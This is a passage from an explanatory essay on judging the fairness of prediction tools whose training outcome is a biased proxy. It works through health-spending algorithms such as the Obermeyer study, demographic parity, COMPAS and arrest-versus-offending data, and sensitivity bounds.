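The other three structures combined a proxy that causes the outcome with one that the outcome causes. Models passed on the true outcome when the proxy they were trained on met its condition, and failed when it didn't.

These results are good evidence that the rules work when the causal diagram is right, but the researchers built the data to match their diagrams. They also made the one input feature raise the risk in one group and lower it in the other, which probably made the violations easier to see than they would be in hospital data.

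Knowing which row of the table applies is harder. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one proxy known to be sound to identify an unsound one, and they leave open how to proceed without one. An assessor with a single set of records and no outside knowledge can't tell whether a system that passes on the proxy also passes on the target or fails on it.

### Demographic parity as a fallback

If the recorded outcome is this unreliable, an assessor might ignore it and compare only selection rates, as researchers have recommended. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists the availability and reliability of the true outcome among the criteria for choosing a metric. It notes that a blood test can settle whether a patient has a disease, while hiring has no equivalent. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) describes a decision diagram by Makhlouf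 and colleagues that leads to demographic parity if the outcome is unreliable or the data probably contain historical or measurement bias. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) also adopts demographic parity because the true answers are generally unavailable when a crowd of possibly biased people supplies the labels.

The tool in the worked example is fair, and it passes demographic parity because it flags 25% of each group. But a tool that chose group B's 250 people at random would also pass, and it would find only about 75 of the people in need in that group.

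Even an accurate tool can be unfair if it selects equal numbers from groups with different levels of need. Suppose 450 people in group B and 300 in group W need care, and each group has 300 places. With perfect targeting, everyone in need in group W would get care, while 150 people in group B would go without.

Supporters of demographic parity usually justify it by assuming that the groups don't really differ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes this position, "We are All Equal", which attributes any difference between groups in the data to biased observation. The opposite position, "What You See Is What You Get", treats the recorded differences as real. We usually can't tell from the records which position is right, because the dispute is about how far to trust those records.

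If the groups really are equal, demographic parity can help developers train a better model as well as avoid a bad outcome column. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that this works when the distortion depends only on a person's true outcome and group. In group B, everyone's recorded probability of need is then 0.6 times the true probability, which makes the scores too low but leaves people in the same order. A hospital that picks the 250 highest scores in each group therefore picks the same people as it would with perfect records.

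*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a related kind of bias. This bias preserves the ranking within each group, so the most accurate model that meets the fairness constraint on the biased data is equivalent to applying a separate threshold to each group's true probabilities.

The repair fails if the distortion varies within a group. Suppose half of group B lives in town, where clinics record 90% of the need, and half lives in the country, where they record 30%. The average is still 60%, but a rural patient with a 50% chance of needing care gets a score of 0.15, while a town patient with a 25% chance gets 0.225. Demographic parity makes the hospital select the right number of people from group B, but it still selects some town patients ahead of rural patients who are more likely to need care. Favier and colleagues make this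 point about health spending, where balancing the totals isn't enough because the model has to change its predictions for the right patients.

Their theory also offers a partial check on the assumption that the groups' true rates are equal. In a small invented dataset, 45 of 63 men (71%) and 10 of 37 women (27%) have a favourable outcome on record. All the men with doctorates have the favourable outcome, and none of the men with only bachelor's degrees do. A distortion that affected all men alike would have left exceptions to this pattern, so the men's true rate must be 71%.

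Among the women with doctorates, 6 of 9 have a recorded favourable outcome, and none of those with only bachelor's degrees do. The records must therefore capture at least two thirds of women's favourable outcomes, so the women's true rate can't be above 41%. This means the groups' true rates differ, unless the distortion was more complicated than the theory assumes. An assessor with real data would need a large sample for this check, and many datasets would pass it even if the assumption were false.

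Demographic parity can also lead a tool to select too many people from a group when some of its members are missing from the data. Suppose the 120 people in group B whose need the clinics missed never appear in the dataset. That leaves 880 people, of whom 180 need care. A perfect tool would select 30% of group W and about 20% of group B. Forcing it to select 30% of both would add 84 people in group B who don't need help, and would do nothing for the 120 who are missing. Favier and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. Of the methods they tested, one that pushed a model towards equal selection rates during training handled distorted outcomes best, but it did poorly when the data left people out selectively.

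In Baumann's simulations, adjusting a model's scores after training worked well against several kinds of bias, but not against a mismeasured target. Enforcing demographic parity also reduced accuracy more than enforcing other fairness criteria did in many of the experiments.

Other repairs depend on assumptions too. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) reweights training examples using an assumed link between the true and the biased outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Blum and Stangl instead require equal true positive rates, and prove that this recovers the best possible classifier under several models of biased data. Their approach has an advantage over demographic parity when need differs between groups. As the worked example shows, the true positive rate stays accurate when records are missing at random within each group. False records or a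 flag that affects recording would distort it, so an assessor would have to rule those out first.

Demographic parity is easiest to defend when separate evidence supports equal rates across groups, as the Florida phone data do for speeding. Dementia rates, however, differ by race, so a screening programme that selected equal shares of each group would probably miss more of the people it was meant to find.

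## How changing the proxy changed the verdict: health spending and health need

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Because this help is expensive, health systems use algorithms to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Unusually for outside researchers studying a commercial product, they had the algorithm's scores, its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and the patients' medical records. They could therefore check the same scores against more than one outcome.

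The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured. The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

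The target outcome was health need. The proxy outcome was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

### The same scores checked against spending and illness

The scores looked fair when measured against spending. Black patients with a median score went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. These differences are 3% to 4%, so an assessor who treated spending as the target would probably have passed the algorithm.

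The same scores were unfair when measured against illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients' illnesses were also more severe at any given score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

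The verdicts differ because spending depends on race as well as health need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including problems with transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor and found that patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

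Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average (1.9 compared with 1.2), but their health spending was only 12% higher ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). Comparing average spending alone might therefore have wrongly suggested that the proxy favoured Black patients.

### How 17.7% became 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. To calculate this, they repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it who had more chronic conditions, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill.

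Suppose a programme has four places. Three go to white patients with 1, 2 and 5 conditions, and one goes to a Black patient with 6. Three other Black patients, with 4, 3 and 1 conditions, fall below the threshold. The patient with 4 replaces the white patient with 1, and the patient with 3 replaces the white patient with 2. The swaps then stop, because the remaining Black patient below the threshold, with 1 condition, is healthier than the remaining white patient above it, with 5. The swaps raise the Black share of the four places from one quarter to three quarters.

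The method assumes that a count of chronic conditions measures need, so mild hypertension counts as much as heart failure. It also uses the conditions patients had in the year the score was meant to predict, which no hospital could know when choosing patients for the programme. The swaps also go in only one direction, so in the example, a white patient with 7 conditions who was below the threshold would stay there, despite being sicker than everyone in the programme.

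For these reasons, 46.5% works better as a measure of how unfair the existing ranking was than as a forecast of whom a better algorithm would select. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of Black patients "receiving additional help", but the simulation covers only automatic identification, and doctors and administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

### Training on a different outcome

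To see what a realistic change would achieve, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. They used the same method each time, left out race, and changed only the outcome each algorithm predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospitalisations), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

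The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest. For example, the patients the total cost algorithm scored highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
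| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own outcome, but accuracy differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled across the three. A developer who compared them only on accuracy would have had little warning that the choice mattered so much.

Whether changing the proxy makes the algorithm less useful depends on the programme's purpose. A health system that wanted to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the chronic conditions algorithm, which captured about a quarter less of total spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues point to evidence that care management mainly works by preventing medical crises, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are closer to that goal of prevention, and the chronic conditions algorithm captured almost as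 large a share of them as the total cost algorithm did (18.2% compared with 18.7%).

Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, but they seem to have done little to correct the biased score. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping the same number from each band, the Black share would have been 18.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%, and enrolling those with the most predicted conditions overall, regardless of score, would have raised it to 29.2%. These simulations leave out administrative rules and anything doctors knew that wasn't in the data, but they give little reason to rely on human review as the remedy.

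Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams kept the algorithm's inputs and training method but had it predict an index combining cost and health instead of future cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

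### What happened when researchers added race

The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic data that imitate them. Mhasawade and colleagues used these data, which cover 48,784 patient-years, to test what happens when a developer adds the patient's race to a spending model to try to make it fairer. They looked at the 55th percentile, where the hospital refers patients to their doctors.

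| Model of spending | Spending at the same score | Chronic conditions at the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Without race | Higher for white patients | Higher for Black patients |
| With race | Equal | Higher for Black patients, by a wider margin |

The first model would appear to overestimate Black patients' risk if tested against spending, but to underestimate it if tested against chronic conditions. Adding race made the score look fairer on spending but less fair on illness, for the same reason as in the earlier example of patients with identical symptoms.

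Leaving race out had not made the commercial algorithm fair either. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) describe a long dispute over whether health algorithms should use race. Supporters argue that using it makes decisions more accurate for every group. That argument is much stronger when the model predicts health need itself. If the model predicts a proxy that depends on race, greater accuracy can mean reproducing that dependence more closely.

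Mhasawade and colleagues treat spending as the biased proxy and chronic conditions as the unbiased one. The spending figures support the first assumption, but the second needs more scrutiny.

### Whether chronic conditions are a sound yardstick

A chronic condition is counted only if a doctor diagnoses it, and diagnosis can depend on race too, as it does for dementia. This could matter here because Black patients in the hospital's data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, although they had more illnesses. They therefore had fewer routine opportunities for a doctor to notice a new condition.

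If doctors missed a larger share of Black patients' conditions than of white patients', the true gap was larger than the recorded one. For example, if the records captured 90% of white patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients', the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0. Black patients at the threshold would then have 42% more conditions, not 26%. Even if the records missed none of Black patients' conditions, they would have to miss more than a fifth of white patients' for the gap to disappear, assuming no false diagnoses. That seems unlikely, so underdiagnosis is a weak objection to the finding that the algorithm was unfair.

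Underdiagnosis is a better objection to the repair. Someone who seldom sees a doctor generates little spending and few diagnoses, so an algorithm trained on either will score them as healthy. The 26.7% share under the chronic conditions algorithm may therefore still be too low. The manufacturer's 84% reduction has the same weakness, since it counts only recorded conditions. At the capture rates above, if a score equalised recorded conditions at 4.0, white patients would have 4.4 true conditions and Black patients would have 5.0.

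The blood pressure and blood sugar results help because they don't depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis, though someone still has to take the measurement. Clinics check blood pressure at most visits, but doctors tend to order HbA1c tests when they already know about or suspect diabetes, so the HbA1c results come from a more selected group of patients.

A count of conditions also doesn't show which ones a patient has. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same illnesses, not just the same number, the spending gap fell from $1,801 to $1,144, so more than a third of the original gap seems to reflect the mix of illnesses. Black patients had much more hypertension and diabetes, for example, but slightly less cancer. The remaining $1,144 is hard to explain by need, especially as Black patients tended to have more severe disease.

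A more basic objection is that the sickest patients may not benefit most from the programme. One patient might have seven conditions that specialists already manage well. Another might have three, including diabetes that a nurse could bring under control before it led to a hospital stay. Ranking by need puts the first patient ahead, even though the programme would help the second more.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who will benefit most is a difficult causal problem, because it requires estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid the problem by assuming that those with the greatest needs benefit most, and the researchers make the same assumption to judge the algorithm on its own terms. The assumption could fail differently by race. Black patients had nearly twice as many emergency visits as white patients (0.35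 a year compared with 0.19), which may mean there were more crises for a nurse to prevent. But the barriers that kept some of them from ordinary care could also keep them from using the programme. Deciding between these possibilities would require evidence of the programme's effects in each group, which data on spending and diagnoses cannot provide.

Coots and colleagues would judge algorithms by their consequences for patients, including benefits such as life-years gained. But their review shows that predicted benefit can be contentious too. One lung cancer model estimates how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and geography, so finding the same tumour may add fewer years to a Black patient's life. The model would rank a patient who would gain 15 years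 above one who would gain 12, even if the only reason for the gap is that the second patient is likely to die earlier of something else.

Whether that counts as an entangled proxy depends on the target. If the target is years of life gained, the difference is real, even if its causes are unjust. If the target is preventing deaths from lung cancer, predicted life-years are entangled with race, because they differ by race even among people whom screening would save from dying of lung cancer.

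### When several outcomes are defensible

Even if everyone agreed that total cost was a poor choice, they might disagree about what should replace it. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices affect who gets selected. They worked with the same synthetic data and the same three outcomes, but also considered blends. After training a separate model for each outcome and putting the predictions on a common scale, they calculated

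combined score = w₁ × predicted total cost + w₂ × predicted avoidable cost + w₃ × predicted chronic conditions

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each set of weights produces a different ranking of the patients. Some public agencies already combine predictions like this. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which prioritises homeless people for housing services, adds up the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits within a year.

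Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. They found that these were 5% for total cost, 0% for avoidable cost and 95% for chronic conditions. Across the models they compared, the share of Black patients varied by more than 10 percentage points, while the share of each health or cost outcome captured varied by less than 5 points. This matches the pattern in the original hospital data.

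A blended outcome can also select more people from a group than any of its component outcomes would alone. In another experiment, Watson-Daniels and colleagues made the protected group mostly middle-aged. One outcome favoured young patients and the other favoured old ones, so neither model selected many people from the group. Averaging the two outcomes cancelled the age effects and moved middle-aged patients up the ranking.

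They also asked how many decisions depended on the choice of outcome. Developers can often build several models that predict a single outcome almost equally well but rank people differently. Switching between such models could change the decision in about 1% to 2% of cases, depending on the outcome, while changing the weights on the three outcomes could change it in nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because the formulas they cite use the number of places as the denominator for the first figure and the number of patients for the second. Still, it suggests that choosing the outcome may matter more than refining the model.

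When the programme had room for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same however the three outcomes were weighted. Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard this stability as a strong justification for selecting those patients. It is only partly reassuring, because all three outcomes come from records of care. A sick person who never reached a clinic could be left out under every weighting.

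Their framework is designed for cases where no outcome is clearly preferable, and total cost fits that description poorly now that researchers have shown how it depends on race. Searching for the weights that select the most Black patients also doesn't take into account whether the selected patients need the places, a limitation it shares with demographic parity. In these data the search happened to favour the outcome closest to illness, but in another dataset it might have favoured a blend that selected more Black patients and fewer sick ones.

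### Whether health systems stopped predicting cost

The algorithm came from Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and Government Technology identified it as a product called Impact Pro. After the study appeared, Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Healthcare Finance News. The model did predict cost well, but the researchers objected to using predicted cost as a measure of need.

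More than four years later, it was unclear whether the rebuilt version had replaced the original. Obermeyer told the US Senate in written testimony (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024) that many of the biased algorithms remained in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". At the hearing, he said he didn't know which version of the algorithm the company was selling (Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). He added that none of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed them.

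This is weaker evidence than a survey of hospitals would be. A company could have changed its product without announcing it, and Obermeyer said only that he had seen no evidence of withdrawal. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, suggested that the algorithms still discriminated against 100 million patients. He got that number by reducing Obermeyer's 2019 estimate of 150 million to allow for one corrected product, so it isn't a measurement.

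Milliman, which sells another set of models that predict costs, responded more openly by announcing that it was testing them for racial bias in care management. California went further and addressed the choice of outcome in law. Its *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires the algorithms that assess members of Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to account for disease burden relative to the use of services, and other risk factors "beyond cost and historical utilization".

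The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) has since developed its own algorithm, RSST, for all Medi-Cal members. One reason, according to DHCS's *RSST Transparency Executive Summary*, was that existing models focused narrowly on cost or use of services, which suggests that at least some of the state's insurance plans were still using such models. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, the new algorithm also flags people who are not using services they probably need. Low use can therefore count as a warning sign, whereas in a spending model it would count as a sign of health. To do this well, the algorithm has to distinguish people who can't get care from people who don't need it, but their records may look much the same.

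Spending is also central to how the US government pays Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. The case against using it is less simple here, because the payments are supposed to cover what a plan will spend. But a formula fitted to past spending will pay less for groups who received too little care, which leaves plans less money to improve that care. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on a study of more than 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries that tested two ways to address this. One changed the formula so that payments for certain racial and ethnic groups met a "fair spending" target, and the other kept the formula but adjusted the payments afterwards. Both require someone to decide what fair spending would have been, which can't be determined from past claims.

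Hospitals may have to ask vendors what their software predicts. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges health system leaders to demand transparency from vendors and to audit products for equity before buying them. He warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

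## How much proxy error overturns a finding: arrest as a stand-in for crime

In the health care case, researchers could check a spending score against recorded illness. Nobody keeps a comparable record of crimes committed, only of arrests and convictions. An assessor can't replace these with a more accurate outcome, but can calculate how inaccurate they would have to be to change a finding about fairness.

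The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among white defendants who were not re-arrested, COMPAS had labelled 23% as high risk, according to Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova. The figure for Black defendants was nearly twice as high, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026). The tool's developer, Northpointe, and several academics replied that the same score meant about the same re-arrest rate in both groups, a criterion called sufficiency. COMPAS couldn't meet both sides' criteria at once because recorded re-arrest was more common among Black defendants. Both sides judged COMPAS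 against re-arrest, so neither tested whether it predicted crime fairly.

### Whether arrests track offending equally

Drug offences show the clearest distortion. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) compared police records from 2017 to 2019 with a national survey of how often people use marijuana. For each county, they divided the number of recorded incidents by the estimated number of days on which residents used the drug. This rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people in 1,494 of 2,083 counties, and less than half as high in only 13.

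Buying habits explain part of the gap. Young Black men reported buying marijuana more often than young white men, and were more likely to buy it from strangers and in public. When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell to 574. But this doesn't make arrest a sound proxy for drug use, because police still record a larger share of drug use among Black people than among white people. Education didn't fix dementia diagnoses as a proxy for the same reason.

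For violent crime, the chance of arrest seems to depend less on the offender's race, so some researchers prefer violent re-arrest as an outcome. Victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the racial make-up of the people police arrest, and officers have less freedom to overlook an assault than marijuana possession. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim.

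| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

Police arrested Black offenders at lower rates than white offenders, the opposite of what we would expect if they were simply quicker to arrest Black suspects. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happen. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

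Violent arrest may still be a biased proxy, even though this result shows little sign of officers treating suspects differently within a city. A tool trained on re-arrests across Tennessee may rate people in Memphis as safer than equally dangerous people in Nashville. Memphis accounts for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders, so the error would affect Black defendants far more than white defendants, making them look safer than they are.

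Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They couldn't separate these explanations with their data. They also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, but the result depended on which crimes they included. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

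All these figures leave out crimes that police never hear about. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) accounts for them using a survey that asks Americans which crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. If police hear about half of all crimes of a given type, each recorded crime counts as two. By this estimate, police hear about roughly half of violent offences and make an arrest in about one in five. The arrest rate was 21% for white offenders and 17% for Black offenders, with standard errors of 7 and 5 percentage points, so the true rates could easily be equal. After adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, only robbery showed a clear gap, with odds of arrest 23% higher for white offenders.

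On average, violent arrest seems less distorted by race than drug arrest, but it is still a poor record of who offends. An assessor also can't use 21% and 17% as the values of s, the share of true cases on record, because those are rates per offence, while COMPAS's outcome is whether police re-arrest a person at all. Someone who commits five offences, each with an independent 20% chance of arrest, has a 67% chance of at least one arrest. To convert one rate into the other, researchers would need to know how often each person offends, but the police data don't identify offenders across incidents.

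### How arrest records hide a gap in the scores

Most of these tools also use arrests as an input, in the form of a criminal record. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five of a Black man's offences and one in ten of a white man's. If each man commits 20 offences, the Black man will typically have four arrests and the white man two, so a tool that counts arrests gives the Black man a higher score. An assessor who compares people with equal numbers of arrests won't notice this disparity, because these two men are never compared with each other.

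Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much this matters for four risk scores in current use. They began with real arrest records from Harris County, Texas. For each type of crime and demographic group, they calculated

offences = arrests / arrest rate

using arrest rates from national surveys. They then assigned the missing offences at random among people in the records, giving more to people with more arrests. Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people, as a share of each tool's range. Among people with similar simulated crime records, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points.

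The second range depends on invented offences and on national arrest rates that may not fit one Texas county. When Zilka and colleagues varied how they distributed the offences, the gap between Black and white people stayed fairly stable, but the gap between Hispanic and white people did not. They suspect that drug and drink-driving arrests account for much of the effect in the only one of the four scores that predicts any new arrest. That would fit the marijuana figures and explain how the gap can be so large when violent arrests show no such bias against Black offenders.

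One of the four tools, OGRS, comes from Britain. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that people often call re-arrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same score. This comparison hides the problem in the example of the two men.

### How sensitivity analysis works

A sensitivity analysis starts with an assumed amount of error and works out every result that would be consistent with it. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova assume that a share α of all white defendants reoffended without getting caught. To keep the explanation simple, they also assume that police catch every Black reoffender and never arrest an innocent person. They consider both assumptions implausible, and show in a supplement how to drop the one about Black reoffenders. When that assumption is in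 place, α is best read as the extra hidden offending among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

In an invented example, a tool with the error rates of COMPAS assesses 1,000 white defendants. Police re-arrest 400 of them, of whom the tool flagged 208 as high risk and missed 192. Of the 600 with no re-arrest, it flagged 138. If α is 12%, then 120 of the 1,000 reoffended without being re-arrested. The assessor doesn't know how many of those 120 the tool flagged, but can work out the metrics for each possibility.

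| Hidden offenders the tool flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring hidden offenders | 23% | 48% | 60% |
| None of the 120 | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| 60 of the 120 | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All 120 | 4% | 37% | 95% |

The false negative rate here is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk. The rows for none and all of the 120 give the limits. In general, let h be the number of hidden offenders. Let FP, FN and TP be the false positives, false negatives and true positives measured on arrests, and let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of people without and with a re-arrest. Then

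(FP − h) / (N₀ − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (N₀ − h)

FN / (N₁ + h) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + h) / (N₁ + h)

TP / (TP + FP) ≤ true share of flags correct ≤ (TP + h) / (TP + FP)

provided the tool flagged at least h of the people with no re-arrest and left at least h of them unflagged. An assessor repeats the calculation for larger and larger values of h until the finding in question no longer holds.

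### Where the findings flip

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova used the Florida data to test whether the COMPAS gap in error rates would disappear if Black and white defendants reoffended equally often. They set α to 12%, which makes the white reoffending rate equal the recorded Black rate. The gaps in the metrics grew for most ways of dividing the hidden offenders between flagged and unflagged. Many people had expected the gap in error rates to disappear because they read the COMPAS dispute as a side effect of unequal re-arrest rates.

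White defendants had the lower false positive rate and the higher false negative rate, so hidden offenders could narrow both gaps only by raising the first rate and lowering the second. Counting them as offenders raises the false positive rate only if the tool flagged fewer than 23% of them, and lowers the false negative rate only if it flagged more than 52%. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one of ProPublica's two gaps is at least as large for crime as for re-arrest, given the assumptions about who gets caught.

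Hidden offenders could also undermine Northpointe's argument that COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and it was about 0.69 in both groups. If 5% of white defendants were hidden offenders, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

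Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova tested calibration in two ways. A regression checks for a consistent racial gap in reoffending among people with the same score, while a chi-squared test checks for a gap at any score, in either direction. They applied both to COMPAS and to a tool they built from Pennsylvania sentencing records. With re-arrest as the outcome, COMPAS passed, but the Pennsylvania tool failed because it overestimated the risk of white offenders.

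| Tool | Test | Hidden white offenders assumed | Result on reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Regression | 4% of white defendants | Can fail |
| COMPAS | Regression | 7% of white defendants | Fails, wherever they are |
| COMPAS | Chi-squared | 20 people, all with a score of 8 | Fails |
| COMPAS | Chi-squared | 30 people, with scores of 6 to 8 | Fails |
| Pennsylvania | Regression | 3% of white offenders | Can pass |
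| Pennsylvania | Chi-squared | 1,001 people | Passes |

The 20 people are a worst case, because the researchers put them all at the score where the recorded racial gap was already largest, and the test then failed. They got the figure of 30 by limiting the hidden offenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded ones. With thousands of defendants in the data, the test can fail even when the unfairness is small. But these results show that passing the test on re-arrest is very little evidence of passing it on crime.

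In Pennsylvania, the 1,001 people would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders, so police would only have to be about 7% more likely to re-arrest a Black reoffender than a white one, if the hidden offenders had the right scores. In the Florida speeding data, police were at least 24% more likely to cite a minority driver than a white driver at the same speed. If low-level offences make up most re-arrests, an error of 7% seems quite possible. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the tool could therefore add a bias, and would also widen the gap in outcomes between the groups.

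For violent crime, however, there is little evidence that the extra hidden offenders are in the white group, and the robbery figures suggest the opposite. An assessor who studies violent re-arrest should run the analysis twice, assuming the extra hidden offenders are in one group and then in the other, and ideally do so separately for places like Memphis and Nashville.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

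Critics of fairness constraints argue that the constraints make a tool less accurate, which in criminal justice means releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that the critics measure accuracy on re-arrest. If re-arrest is a biased measure of crime, a constraint that makes the tool worse at predicting re-arrest may make it better at predicting crime.

Suppose a tool flags ten Black defendants, of whom six reoffend and police catch all six. A fairness constraint makes it flag ten white defendants instead, of whom eight reoffend but police catch only five. The change loses one correct flag when measured by arrests but gains two when measured by crime. The two measures disagree because police missed three white reoffenders. If police had still caught five but missed only one, the change would make no difference when measured by crime. If they had missed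 none, it would lose one correct flag on both measures.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a loss of accuracy in predicting re-arrest doesn't prove a loss of accuracy in predicting crime. Their stronger conclusion, that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy in the case of COMPAS, is harder to accept. They acknowledge that reliable figures exist only on whom police arrest, not on who commits crimes. Without figures on who commits crimes, nobody can show that the fairness-constrained tool predicts crime as well as the original. For some violent crimes, the offenders who are never arrested may even be disproportionately Black, in which case the constraint would reduce accuracy more than it appears to in the arrest data.

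### Automating the calculation

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova had to derive separate formulas for each metric, which few assessors have the time or training to do. In *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues present software that computes the bounds. The user draws a diagram of what influences what, such as race affecting both offending and the chance of arrest, then sets a limit on the error, for example that the proxy is wrong for at most 5% of people, and adds any further assumptions. The software searches all the models that fit the diagram, the data and the assumptions, and reports the lowest and highest values the metric can take. The only data it needs are each person's group, recorded outcome and predicted outcome, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the prediction tool's inputs.

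The software reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds. It also handles two other problems, alone or in combination with a faulty proxy. First, outcomes may be missing for part of the population, as re-arrests are for jailed defendants. Second, the organisation may influence the outcome through a separate decision. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default.

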